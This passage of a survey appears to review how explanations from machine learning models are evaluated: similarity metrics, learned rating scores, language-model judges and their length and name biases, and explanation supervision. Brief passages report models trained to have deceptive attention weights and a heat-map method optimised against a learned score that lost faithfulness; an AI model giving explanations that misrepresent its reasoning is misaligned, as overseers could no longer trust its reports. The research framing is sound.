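The first uses artificial data. Sellam and colleagues took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and made about 6.5 million altered copies by having BERT fill in blanked-out words, by translating passages into another language and back, and by dropping words. The model learned to predict nine properties of each pair, including its BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore values, how likely one text is as a round-trip translation of the other, and whether one implies or contradicts the other. Only this last property is aimed directly at errors like the missing or added "not".

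In the second stage, the model learned from several thousand human ratings of translations. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted rating ŷ and the human rating y:

loss = (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

On translations into English from a 2017 competition, BLEURT scores had a correlation of 0.82 with human ratings of single sentences, compared with 0.77 for the better version of BERTScore and 0.48 for BLEU. Correlations for explanations were much lower. A translation has to preserve the meaning of its source, but an explanation can be good even if it gives a different reason from the reference.

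### Explanations of three diagrams

Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, tested the measures on explanations written by people. They showed 85 participants three Bayesian networks, including one in which a burglary or an earthquake sets off an alarm, and asked them to interpret the networks in words. After cleaning, the dataset, ExBAN, had 250 explanations. A second group of 56 people rated some of the explanations for informativeness and clarity on a scale from 1 to 7.

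Raters often disagreed. Clinciu and colleagues counted a rating of 5 or more as good and dropped any explanation whose good and bad ratings were equal in number or differed by one, which left 142 explanations. Agreement on these, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which has the same scale as kappa), was still only 0.38 for informativeness and 0.32 for clarity. They chose explanations with top marks on both scales as references.

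The correlation with informativeness was 0.39 for BLEURT, 0.37 for BERTScore and 0.13 for BLEU-4. Clinciu and colleagues conclude that measures based on word vectors do better than those based on word overlap. The comparison with BLEU-4 exaggerates the difference, because few short explanations share a run of four words with any reference. BLEU-2 reached 0.33, which is 0.04 to 0.06 below BERTScore and BLEURT, and with at most 142 explanations a gap that small could easily be chance.

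The averages don't show that metrics can misrank individual explanations. Raters gave one explanation of a diagram about the price of a crop 7 for both informativeness and clarity. They gave another explanation of the same diagram, "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??", 2 for informativeness and 1.5 for clarity. BLEU-1 scored the worse explanation higher (0.28 against 0.18), and BERTScore gave both 0.20. Only BLEURT scored the better one clearly higher (0.51 against 0.30).

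The design favours all the measures because it excludes contested cases and uses references that the raters had already liked. A high score therefore means that an explanation is similar to one the raters liked. In an ordinary dataset, the references come from whoever took the job of writing them.

### Machine explanations of answers about images

Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021), in *e-ViL*, ran a larger study with machine explanations. Four models answered questions about images and explained their answers on three datasets:

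- VQA-X has questions about photographs, such as what activity someone is doing.
- e-SNLI-VE replaces the first sentence of each e-SNLI pair with the photograph it describes.
- VCR has questions about film scenes, many of which need general knowledge about people and situations.

For each model and dataset, Kayser and colleagues sampled 300 cases with a correct answer. Crowd workers first answered the question themselves, then said whether the explanation justified the answer: yes (scored as 1), weak yes (2/3), weak no (1/3) or no (0). The researchers discarded a worker's rating if the worker had answered the question wrong. Three workers judged each case, which gave usable ratings for 3,566 explanations. The table shows the rank correlations between these ratings and each measure, alongside the ExBAN results for informativeness.

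| Measure | ExBAN | e-ViL, all | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.13 | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.238 | 0.399 | 0.131 | 0.050 |
| METEOR | 0.09 | 0.288 | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 |
| CIDEr | not tested | 0.245 | 0.404 | 0.133 | 0.093 |
| SPICE | not tested | 0.235 | 0.407 | 0.162 | 0.116 |
| BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 |
| BLEURT | 0.39 | 0.248 | 0.338 | 0.208 | 0.128 |

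The best overall correlation, 0.293, is low. The two studies also rank the measures differently. METEOR is the worst in ExBAN and nearly the best in e-ViL, while BLEURT is the best in ExBAN and unremarkable in e-ViL. The results support only a weak recommendation of BERTScore, which does fairly well in both.

The type of question matters more than the choice of measure. Even the lowest-scoring measure on VQA-X does better than the best one on VCR. Kayser and colleagues suggest that VCR explanations are more complex and speculative, so there are more ways to explain the same answer. In their example, one explanation of why a girl is happy might mention her smile and another the goal her team has just scored. Both would be right, but they would share hardly any words. In VQA-X, people can often guess the explanation from the question and answer without seeing the picture. If the answer is "surfing",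 nearly everyone will mention a surfboard and a wave, so a good explanation will probably resemble the reference. Similarity works as a stand-in for quality when a question has one obvious explanation, but people arguably need explanations least for those questions.

The workers also judged the human references, without knowing which explanations people had written. On the 0-to-100 version of the scale, the references averaged 84.5 for VQA-X, 77.3 for VCR and 76.2 for e-SNLI-VE, while the best model averaged 71.5, 65.1 and 68.9. Only 51% to 66% of judgements of the references were an unqualified "yes", and for e-SNLI-VE 17% were "no" or "weak no". Some of those failures arose because Kayser and colleagues built e-SNLI-VE mostly from explanations that were written about a sentence and then attached to a photograph.

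Even so, Kayser and colleagues used a combination of BERTScore, ROUGE-L, SPICE, CIDEr and METEOR to choose their models' training settings, because human ratings for every setting would have cost too much. An earlier experiment on VQA-X suggests that such scores can understate an improvement that human raters notice. Wu, Chen and Mooney (2020), in *Improving VQA and its Explanations by Comparing Competing Explanations*, improved an explanation system by showing it human explanations from similar cases. Its human evaluation score rose from 49.5 to 55.6, while SPICE rose from 18.6 to 18.7 and METEOR from 20.0 to 20.4. All five measures they used improved, but someone looking only at SPICE would have seen almost no change.

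### Descriptions of units inside a network

Researchers have also used text similarity to evaluate explanations of a network's parts. An image network contains thousands of units, or neurons, that each respond to some features of an image. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) presents MILAN, a system that describes each unit in words. The researchers collected reference descriptions for about 20,000 units in seven networks. For each unit, they found the 15 images that activated it most, masked everything except the regions it responded to, and asked three crowd workers to say in one sentence what the regions showed.

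MILAN learns from these sentences. For a set of regions E, it picks the description d that maximises

log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d)

The first term favours descriptions that a person would probably give for these regions, and the second penalises descriptions that people would give for almost any unit. The researchers tested MILAN on networks whose descriptions it had not been trained on and compared it with NetDissect, which picks a one-word label from a fixed list. The scores are BERTScores against the human descriptions, and the last column shows how well people's descriptions matched one another.

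| Network and training images | MILAN | NetDissect | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, Places | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| ResNet, Places | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

MILAN's descriptions match human descriptions better than human descriptions match one another, and on ResNet so do one-word labels. The last column may not be strictly comparable with the others. For example, a machine description has an advantage if it is scored against the closest of three human references while each person is compared with only one other. But people do describe the same unit very differently. They described one unit as "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes", among other answers. MILAN's descriptions are shorter than the human ones (2.7 words against 4.5) and use about 1,000 different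 words, compared with 4,600 for people. Short, common phrases may be closer on average to whatever anyone writes.

The researchers call this comparison a sanity check and say that it isn't direct evidence that MILAN is useful or reliable. Their stronger evidence comes from changing a network. They trained a classifier on photographs, half of which had the correct label written in the corner, and tested it on photographs with random labels in the corner. Accuracy was 58.8%. They then looked for units whose MILAN descriptions mentioned text, words or letters, and deleted 13 of them. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points, or by 3.1 if they didn't use the test images to decide when to stop deleting units. When they chose units the same way but without the descriptions, accuracy rose by less than a point. This experiment tests whether the descriptions are true of the network without comparing them with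 human wording.

Other researchers reused MILAN's human descriptions as a benchmark. In *DeViL* (2023), the average BERTScores were 0.362 for MILAN, 0.381 for a general image-captioning method and 0.382 for DeViL itself, so this measure couldn't distinguish the last two. More recent work relies less on matching texts. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) still scores descriptions by embedding similarity, but only for a network's final layer, where each unit has a known label. For earlier layers, it measures how consistently the description fits what activates the unit. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) has a language model write a description from a few examples and then use it to sort new examples by whether they activate the unit. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) uses people to judge whether a description fits an image. Its methods together cut the estimated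 cost of a large study from $108,000 to $720, and careful selection of the images accounts for about a 30-fold reduction. This makes the main argument for text similarity, that asking people is too expensive, much weaker.

### Newer models and newer embeddings

Models in the ExBAN and e-ViL period wrote much worse than current ones, and Sellam and colleagues had already warned that a measure fitted to older systems may fail to tell better ones apart. Researchers still use the measures. In November 2026, Sun reported BLEU and BERTScore against human explanations for e-SNLI and ComVE as a sign of plausibility.

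Explanations from current models are also less similar to the human references, but the reason may not be quality. In 2018, explanations from Camburu and colleagues' best model were closer to the human references than another person's were. *EVADE* found that recent language models' explanations were less similar to human ones than human explanations were to each other. The older model had learned from hundreds of thousands of explanations in the same dataset, and MILAN had learned from sentences collected in the same way as its references. A model trained on the annotators' style has an advantage on any of these measures. In *EVADE*, similarity mostly rose after poor explanations were filtered out, so the scores probably partly reflect quality as well.

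Several recent tests of similarity measures use texts that resemble explanations. *SEFORA* (2026) uses comments on student essays. Annotators scored how similar two comments were, so the study tests whether the measures capture similarity, separately from quality. BLEU correlated below 0.1 with the annotators' scores, and BERTScore and two small sentence-embedding models correlated below 0.3. A large embedding model from OpenAI reached 0.67, but only when the researchers put a phrase describing the material before each comment, and they still judged it too unreliable for evaluation. Papers on explanations most often use the measures that did worst in this test.

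*BenGER* (2026), a study of German law, shows that newer measures aren't always better. For 45 written solutions to legal cases, the correlation with the average human grade was 0.70 for BLEU, 0.68 for ROUGE and 0.72 for METEOR, but only 0.32 for sentence embeddings. Legal reasoning has a fixed structure and a technical vocabulary, so a solution without the right terms is probably missing the right steps. The graders also worked from a rubric based on the same reference solution, which guarantees some correlation, and the length of the solutions explains part of it.

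A measure can also be too lenient. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which tests whether simplified legal sentences keep their meaning, BERTScore was higher than the human rating in 82% of cases, probably in part because its raw scores fall in a narrow range. Even so, a fixed threshold such as 0.9 would let through sentences that people consider inaccurate.

LLM judges have largely replaced other methods of scoring similarity between written explanations. *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) found a correlation of 0.40 for BERTScore and up to 0.80 for a language model prompted to act as a judge.

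### What a correlation with ratings can establish

A low correlation is partly the raters' fault. If people disagree, no measure can predict their ratings perfectly, and the highest possible correlation is roughly the square root of the ratings' reliability. Treat the ExBAN agreement of 0.38 as the reliability of a single rater. Combining three raters raises it to

(3 × 0.38) / (1 + 2 × 0.38) = 0.65

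and the square root of 0.65 is 0.80. On this rough estimate, BLEURT's 0.39 is about half of what was achievable. That is better than it first looks, but still poor for deciding between two explanations.

Averages can be much more reliable than single scores. *CUS-QA* (2025) tests measures on answers to questions about local knowledge. When it ranked whole systems by their average scores, BLEU and ROUGE-L correlated above 0.85 with human judgements of correctness. On individual answers, even the best measures, which were language models, reached only 0.6 to 0.8. The 0.88 that Anderson and colleagues report for SPICE is also a correlation between system averages, whereas the ExBAN and e-ViL figures are for single explanations, so those numbers alone don't show that SPICE works on captions and fails on explanations. Averaging reduces random errors, but it doesn't correct for the points a system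 loses on every case because it words its explanations differently from the human ones.

A correlation also depends on how varied the texts are. In e-ViL, workers marked between 7% and 14% of each model's explanations as nonsensical, such as "a woman is a woman". A measure that only detected nonsense would have correlated with those ratings, but it would find little nonsense in current models' explanations, which are nearly all fluent.

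Raters may favor the wrong qualities. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with text length, which was stronger than the correlation between ratings and any similarity measure in the overall ExBAN or e-ViL results. Texts that were harder to read also got higher ratings. A researcher could therefore raise a measure's correlation with ratings by making it sensitive to length.

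Finally, the ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. RVT, one of the four e-ViL models, has a separate component for writing explanations, like the system that Jacovi and Goldberg describe. A BERT model picks the answer, and GPT-2 writes the explanation from the question, the answer and a list of objects detected in the image, without access to BERT's calculations. Workers still rated RVT's explanations second-best of the four on average, so a measure that predicted their ratings perfectly would also have ranked RVT second.

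## Scores learned from human judgements, and language models as judges

An explanation can convince people and still get a low similarity score because it gives a different reason from the reference. To avoid this, researchers can train a model to predict how people would rate an explanation, or ask a large language model for a rating. Neither approach needs a reference explanation for each new case. But the score is useful only if it matches people's ratings of new explanations. Several recent studies report good agreement, but their evidence is weaker than it appears from their main figures.

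### Fitting a score to ratings or choices

People rate explanations on a scale or choose the better of two explanations of the same case. Researchers then fit a function f that takes the input, the model's output and an explanation, and returns a number. With ratings, they minimise the average squared difference between the predicted and human ratings, which is also the loss used to train BLEURT. Unlike BLEURT, f doesn't need a reference text to score an explanation.

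With choices, a common method converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If raters preferred explanation a to explanation b, the loss for that pair is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(f(a) − f(b))))

preference loss = −log P(a preferred to b)

Suppose f gives 3.2 to the highlight "acting is superb" and 2.2 to the highlight "cinema". The difference of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.73 that people prefer the first. The loss is 0.31 if they do and 1.31 if they prefer "cinema". Training on choices avoids the problem that one rater may give a 3 where another gives a 4 for the same quality, but it determines only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a score trained on choices can't show whether the better of two explanations is any good.

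A learned score can give high marks to both "acting is superb" and "left the cinema smiling", although they share no words. But it also learns whatever else influenced the raters, including a preference for long texts or smooth heat maps.

Researchers test a learned score on explanations that they left out of the training data. But if the training and test sets include explanations of the same photograph, f can do well by memorising which photographs got high ratings. If both sets include the same explanation method, f can learn to recognise the method from how its explanations look and predict its usual rating. People mostly want such a score for evaluating new methods, so the test should include methods that were absent from training. A test on a new domain, such as X-rays after training on photographs of animals, is harder still.

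### A filter for GPT-3's explanations

Wiegreffe and colleagues introduced an early learned score for free-text explanations in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2022). They gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, a few examples of questions with answers and explanations, then asked it to explain the correct answers to new questions. Better-written examples led to better explanations.

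Raters often preferred GPT-3's explanations to those of crowd workers. In more detailed ratings, the explanations were mostly factual and grammatical, but they could have added more new information and supported the answer better. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore had GPT-3 write several explanations for each case, asked people whether each was acceptable, and trained a second model to predict their answers. This model consistently picked out explanations that people accepted. However, acceptability is subjective, and it correlated only partly with the more specific ratings.

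The filter predicts whether people will accept an explanation of a given answer. GPT-3 received the correct answer, so neither the filter nor the preferences are about how a model reached its own answer.

### PASTA: predicting ratings of image explanations

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, built a learned score for image explanations on a much larger scale. Their dataset, PASTA, has about 633,000 ratings and covers 1,000 images, seven kinds of classifier and 20 explanation methods. The 2024 preprint, which has the same title, lists 250 images from each of four sources: indoor scenes; everyday objects and animals; a small set of cats, dogs and cars; and monuments in four architectural styles.

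Fourteen of the methods produce heat maps. The other six produce concept explanations. Most of these come from classifiers that first estimate which named features an image contains, such as a wheel, a beak or a pointed arch, and then predict the class from those features. The explanation lists the features that mattered to the prediction.

Only 24 people gave all the ratings, an average of about 26,000 each. A psychologist helped design the procedure, which included training and continuous monitoring. Five people answered each question about each explanation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Kazmierczak and colleagues asked several questions because a heat map can be clear and still be a bad explanation, for example if it highlights a dog to explain the label "cat".

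To compute the score, they used existing models that represent images and text as vectors in a shared space. A heat map goes in as a picture, laid over the original image, and a concept explanation goes in as a sentence. A small network then takes the vector and the label and predicts the most common of the five ratings. Its loss adds a term for the order of the explanations and a similarity term to the squared error:

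loss = α × similarity loss + β × squared error + γ × ranking loss

The weights α, β and γ set the importance of each term. No image or explanation method appeared in both the training and the test data. The table shows the rank correlation with the most common human rating, both for the version that did best on the first question and for one randomly chosen rater.

| Question to raters | Learned score | One rater |
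|---|---|---|
| Is the explanation consistent with how I would explain the predicted class? | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Can it be trusted? | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Is it easy to understand? | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Could people of any background understand it? | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| How much does it change when the image changes slightly? | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| How much does it change when the image changes a lot? | 0.20 | 0.79 |

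The figures for one rater overstate the human ceiling, because that rater's own vote helps decide the most common rating, but the learned score still falls well short of them. Its squared error of 0.99 on the first question means a typical error of about one point on the five-point scale. Kazmierczak and colleagues attribute the better results on the first two questions to more varied ratings and stronger agreement between raters. But raters agreed about as well on the last two questions as on the first, so disagreement can't explain the poor results there. As the paper describes it, the network receives one explanation at a time, while raters answered those two questions by comparing explanations from before and after the image changed.

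A correlation of 0.50 on unseen methods is a good result, because the score can't have reached it just by recognising familiar methods. That correlation is probably enough to compare methods over many images, but not to choose between two explanations of the same image. The test doesn't cover new domains, and Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that the score may not transfer to them.

The first question, like the rating instructions in *Disagreeing Rationales*, asks people to judge closeness to a reference they imagine. Kazmierczak and colleagues use the version of their score trained on this question in all their applications, so the score predicts closeness to references that 24 people imagined.

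**Heat maps and concept explanations.** Raters answered the same questions about all the explanations, so the two kinds can be compared directly. Heat maps did better on the first five questions and worse on the last. Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that heat maps take less effort to read, and that laying one over the image makes changes in it harder to notice. But most concept explanations also came from different classifiers than the heat maps did, so the comparison isn't only about format. The preprint says that using the same concepts throughout meant the trained versions weren't always the best possible. Raters also preferred heat maps from ResNet50, an older image network, to those from two other classifiers, which shows that the choice of classifier affects ratings.

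**Using the score in place of people.** Kazmierczak and colleagues also used the score to select the best heat map for each image from several methods. Nearly half the selected maps came from FullGrad, the method human raters had liked most. The selected maps averaged 0.063 on a faithfulness test, compared with 0.058 for all the methods together. The researchers conclude that selecting by the score doesn't harm faithfulness, but both values are close to zero on a correlation scale, so there was little faithfulness to lose.

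In another experiment, Kazmierczak and colleagues modified RISE, a method that covers an image with random masks and weights each mask by the classifier's response. They replaced some or all of that response with the learned score. With full replacement, the predicted rating for a photograph of a home or hotel rose from 4.13 to 4.32, but the faithfulness result fell from 0.098 to 0.033. The map highlighted irrelevant areas and left out relevant ones. For a second image, faithfulness hardly changed (0.069 to 0.067). The experiment illustrates the risk of training against a learned score, though two images are too few to show how often faithfulness falls. The score also favours large heat maps, which fits the finding by Mohseni and colleagues that raters mind missing parts of an object more than extra background.

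### Asking a language model to judge

An LLM judge needs no training on ratings. Researchers write a prompt with the case, the explanation and a rubric, and the model returns a grade, usually with a short justification. They can also include a reference explanation and ask whether both give the same reason. A capable model can then recognise a paraphrase or detect an added "not", which similarity measures often fail to do. But a judge given a reference will still mark down a good explanation that gives a different reason, unless the rubric allows other reasons.

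A judge can also compare two explanations without treating either as the standard. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether a person or an AI had written a text, in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. The models had to list their observations, giving for each an exact quotation, the conclusion it supported and its strength. They then had to name the decisive factors. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the evidence in pairs of explanations from different models for 2,854 documents, and two people checked its matching. The models largely cited the same evidence and interpreted it the same way, but they agreed less about which evidence was decisive.

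People checked the judge in this study but didn't write explanations, so the agreement is between models. Desai and colleagues compared the models with people only indirectly, by noting that the cues the models cited match those in earlier analyses of AI writing. Matching quotations is also easier for a judge than grading quality, because anyone can check whether two explanations quote the same passage.

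Without a reference, the judge has to rely on the case itself, and it may not have all the relevant material. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) studied models that classify an image after seeing a few labelled examples and explain their choice in terms of visible features. GPT-5-thinking-mini graded the explanations on nine criteria from 1 to 5. To save computation, the researchers gave it the image being classified but not the labelled examples, so it couldn't check, for example, a claim that a flower had broader petals than those in the examples.

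To measure the effect of the examples, Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues ran a second judge, a Qwen model, with and without them. Its two sets of grades had a rank correlation of 0.83 for comprehensibility but only 0.43 for freedom from invented details. One would expect this difference, because judging whether a text is readable doesn't require the images.

Three researchers also graded 192 of the 4,608 explanations, with two grading each one. The table shows how well GPT-5-thinking-mini's grades matched the average of the two human grades.

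| Criterion | Rank correlation | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions all the important features | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Comprehensible | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Follows the instructions | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Distinguishes the class from the alternatives | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Logically coherent | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Specific | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Concise | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Free of invented details | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Counts features correctly | 0.23 | 0.87 |

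Six of the nine correlations are above 0.60, the threshold that Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues set for substantial agreement. They don't report how well the researchers agreed with one another, so the judge's correlations can't be compared with agreement between humans. They argue that the correlations for conciseness and invented details are low because nearly all the explanations scored close to 5, not because the judge is unreliable. That is plausible for conciseness, where the average error is small. But a judge used to check for invented details needs to find the few bad cases, and a correlation of 0.38 gives little reason to trust it to do so, whatever the cause.

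### Agreement on averages and on single explanations

A judge can match people's average rating for each method and still rank the explanations within each method wrongly. Suppose people rate three explanations from one method 5, 4 and 3, and three from another method 3, 2 and 1. A judge rates the first three 3, 4 and 5 and the others 1, 2 and 3. The judge and the people both give the first method an average of 4 and the second an average of 2, but the judge reverses people's order within each method, and the correlation over all six explanations is only 0.2.

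*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.69 between human ratings and those of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's model from earlier that year. The model rated explanations of predictions made from tables of data, such as whether a customer would leave a phone company. It rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, taking the point of view of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user, and produced 138,016 ratings in total.

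The comparison with people is much smaller. Forty-eight participants rated six explanations of one customer's case, and the main analysis uses the four that consist only of text. Each of these four was rated on eight qualities, which gives 32 averages for people and 32 for the model. The 0.69 is the correlation between these two sets of averages.

Much of that correlation may come from differences between the qualities rather than between the explanations. Over its full set of text-only ratings, GPT-5.4 gave average scores of 5.70 for clarity and 2.89 for actionability (whether the explanation helps the user to act). If people also rate these explanations higher for clarity than for actionability, the 32 pairs will correlate even if the model can't tell which of the four explanations is best. The correlations for single qualities avoid this problem, but each is based on only four explanations.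 They range from 1.0 for simplicity and transparency to 0.20 for trust calibration and −0.89 for actionability. Four explanations can be ranked in only 24 orders, so random guessing would produce a perfect correlation about once in 24 tries. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call these figures exploratory and say that the model's ratings can't replace those of people.

The two sets of 32 averages differed by an average of 0.87 points on the seven-point scale. The model's ratings were higher in some cases and lower in others, so overall they were only 0.26 points higher.

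*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* has more data on single explanations. Fourteen language models rated explanations of film recommendations on six statements, such as "The explanation helps me understand why I saw this recommendation". There were 18 kinds of explanation, which differed in the information included in the prompt that produced them. A group of 216 people rated a sample of 100 explanations of five kinds on the same statements, and each explanation received about 17 ratings.

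For four of the five kinds of explanation, the average ratings from people and models differed by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale. The exception was the shortest explanations, which people rated 3.12 on average and the models 2.61. Individual ratings agreed less closely than the averages. Even Grok 4.1 Fast, the model closest to people, had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45 with them and a rank correlation of 0.41. Larger models generally agreed with people more than smaller models did.

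People agreed with one another even less, with an alpha between 0.04 and 0.11 depending on the kind of explanation. A judge can therefore agree better with people's average judgement than people agree with one another. Such a judge may be good enough for choosing a kind of explanation that suits most users, but it doesn't predict what a particular user will think.

Averages over different qualities can hide disagreements too. People gave their highest ratings to the statement that the explanation would help them notice wrong recommendations (3.78 on average), while the models' average was below 3. People's ratings of this quality also correlated with their ratings of the others, but in the models' ratings it was almost unrelated to them.

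### Comparing a judge with a constant answer

Percentage agreement can look impressive when nearly all the explanations are good. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) tested three LLM judges on explanations of software failures. Twelve people with software engineering backgrounds marked 24 explanations as pass or fail on four criteria, and the judges did the same. The study compares each judge's labels with those of individual people rather than with averages.

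| Criterion | Judge and person agree | People's labels that are "pass" | Judges' labels that are "pass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 86.2% | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| Explains the chain of causes | 74.3% | 78.1% | 93.4% |
| Gives usable next steps | 87.5% | 90.3% | 95.6% |
| Is brief | 57.9% | 58.3% | 90.3% |

The second column of figures casts doubt on Porbeck and colleagues' conclusion that the judges are a reliable substitute for people on the first three criteria. A judge that passed every explanation without reading it would agree with people 91.0% of the time on the first criterion, 78.1% on the second and 90.3% on the third. The three judges' average agreement with people was slightly lower than that of such a judge on all four criteria. One of them, Grok 4.1 Fast, passed every explanation on next steps, the third criterion, so its agreement there was exactly 90.3%. Kappa,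 calculated from the averages in the table, is below 0.1 on all four criteria.

All 24 explanations came from the same model, which had received all the available evidence about each bug, and most were good. The result therefore doesn't show that the judges are bad. A useful test would need more bad explanations. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues dealt with this by including a misclassified image in every group for which one was available.

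The same problem affects tolerance-weighted agreement, a measure that Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues introduce. It gives a judge 1 for matching a human grade, 0.75 for being one grade off and 0 for anything further away. The judge scored 0.92 for conciseness, though its rank correlation there was only 0.50. If all the human grades are 4 or 5, a judge that always answers 5 can't score below 0.75.

Porbeck and colleagues also checked the grades without relying on human opinion, by testing whether language models could fix a bug when given an explanation of it. When the explanation prompt included three types of evidence, DeepSeek-V3.2 fixed the bug in 89% of attempts with explanations from the highest-scoring quarter and 34% of attempts with explanations from the lowest. Without an explanation, it succeeded in 50% of attempts. The scores therefore partly reflect explanation quality, although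 some of the gap may arise because difficult bugs are harder to explain and to fix. The scores also include two automatic checks, for readability and for references to the code.

### Length, style and reputation

Language-model judges can agree with people because both share a bias. In the recommender study, length correlated slightly more strongly with the models' ratings (0.51) than with people's (0.46). Text that was harder to read also tended to get higher ratings, especially from the models. The correlation between ratings and a standard measure of reading ease was −0.53 for models and −0.31 for people.

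If people and a judge had nothing in common except their preference for length, their ratings would still correlate at about 0.46 × 0.51 = 0.23. Researchers can correct for this with a partial correlation, which estimates how well two sets of ratings agree among texts of the same length:

partial correlation = (r_HJ − r_HL × r_JL) / √((1 − r_HL²)(1 − r_JL²))

Here H stands for human ratings, J for the judge's ratings and L for length. With the figures above, a correlation of 0.50 between the judge and people would fall to 0.35. The correction may go too far, since the extra information in some long explanations makes them better. A more direct test is to insert sentences that add no new information and see whether the grade goes up.

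The software study suggests that language-model judges can be too tolerant of length even when the rubric asks for brevity. The judges passed 90% of explanations as brief, while people passed 58%. People also found brevity the hardest criterion to apply, and the twelve of them did not all agree on any of the 24 explanations.

Both people and language models can miss false statements written in a confident style. The kind of film explanation that people liked most contained invented statements about the user and the system. The language models rated it second, only 0.04 points behind their highest-rated kind, even though their prompts listed three films that the user had watched. The explanations also affected the models' ratings of the recommended films themselves. For the same films, DeepSeek's average rating of recommendation quality ranged from 1.33 to 3.11 across the 18 kinds of explanation.

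Judges may also respond to what they know about a method. *XAI-ARENA* asked GPT-5.4 to rate the faithfulness of each explanation, meaning how closely it reflected the model's real reasoning. The prompt named the explanation method and the type of model, but GPT-5.4 had no access to the model's calculations. The choice of method accounted for 87% of the variation in the ratings, and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, got the highest. Logistic regression, which has a reputation for being easy to interpret, got higher ratings than any other type of model. These results are consistent with GPT-5.4 rating the names rather than the explanations.

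Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared the faithfulness ratings for SHAP and LIME with a removal test similar to comprehensiveness and found a correlation of −0.13. The ratings did correlate with the explanations' stability under small changes to the input (0.66 to 0.75). This may be because SHAP is generally more stable than LIME and also got higher ratings. Repeating the ratings with the method names hidden or swapped would show how much the names affect them.

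Another known concern is that judges favour text from their own model family. The software study found no sign of this. GPT-5-mini wrote all 24 explanations and, as a judge, passed fewer of them on every criterion than the other two judges did.

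## Training experiments that push machine explanations towards human ones

An agreement score can also be a training target. In *explanation supervision*, researchers train a model, or the system that explains it, to give explanations closer to human ones, then check what else has changed. These experiments vary agreement deliberately, whereas most comparisons of agreement scores are between models or methods that also differ in other ways.

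### What the extra term changes

Most of these methods add a second term to the usual training objective:

total loss = task loss + λ × distance(e, h)

The task loss measures how badly the model predicts the labels. The distance between the machine explanation e and the reference explanation h could be 1 minus an agreement score. The weight λ sets how much extra task loss to accept for closer agreement. Suppose one version of the film-review classifier relies on "cinema" and another on "superb". Their task losses are 0.10 and 0.12, and their explanations' distances from a reader's highlight are 0.8 and 0.2. With λ = 0, the "cinema" version has the lower total. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 0.18 and 0.14, so the "superb" version has the lower total even though it predicts labels slightly worse.

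In this example, the second term changes how the classifier works. Whether it does so in practice depends on what researchers train:

- **The model's own reliance on its input.** The explanation comes from the same parameters as the prediction, for instance from gradients. To bring it closer to the human one, training has to change those parameters.
- **A separate explanation generator.** One component predicts the label and another learns to produce what people would say. If they share no parameters, the distance can fall to zero while the predictions stay exactly as they were.
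- **A learned score used as a reward.** A model of human ratings replaces h, and the explainer learns to produce whatever that model rates highly.

Codella, Hind and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Meaningful Explanations*, set out to imitate human explanations. They train a system to predict a label y and an explanation e together from an input x:

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) × p(e | y, x)

In one experiment, a non-expert sorted photographs of skin lesions into 47 groups of similar-looking images, and each image's group served as the explanation of its diagnosis. Codella and colleagues say that their method tries to replicate a human user's reasoning rather than probe a model's. Accuracy on the explanations therefore measures how well the system predicts the ones people give.

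A penalty on attention may make a model's attention weights match human explanations better without changing what the model relies on, even though the weights come from inside the model. DeYoung and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers easily trained models to have deceptive attention weights.

### Penalties for relying on the wrong evidence

Zaidan and colleagues used their film-review highlights to train a support vector machine, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. For each highlighted passage, they made a copy of the review with that passage deleted. The classifier then had to be more confident about the original than about the copy:

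y × [score(x) − score(x without r)] ≥ μ

Here y is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, r is the highlighted passage and μ is the required gap. The training objective adds a penalty whenever the gap is smaller than μ. The quantity in brackets closely resembles comprehensiveness, but it is computed for a human highlight and uses the classifier's score instead of a probability. The method therefore trains the classifier to depend on the words a person marked.

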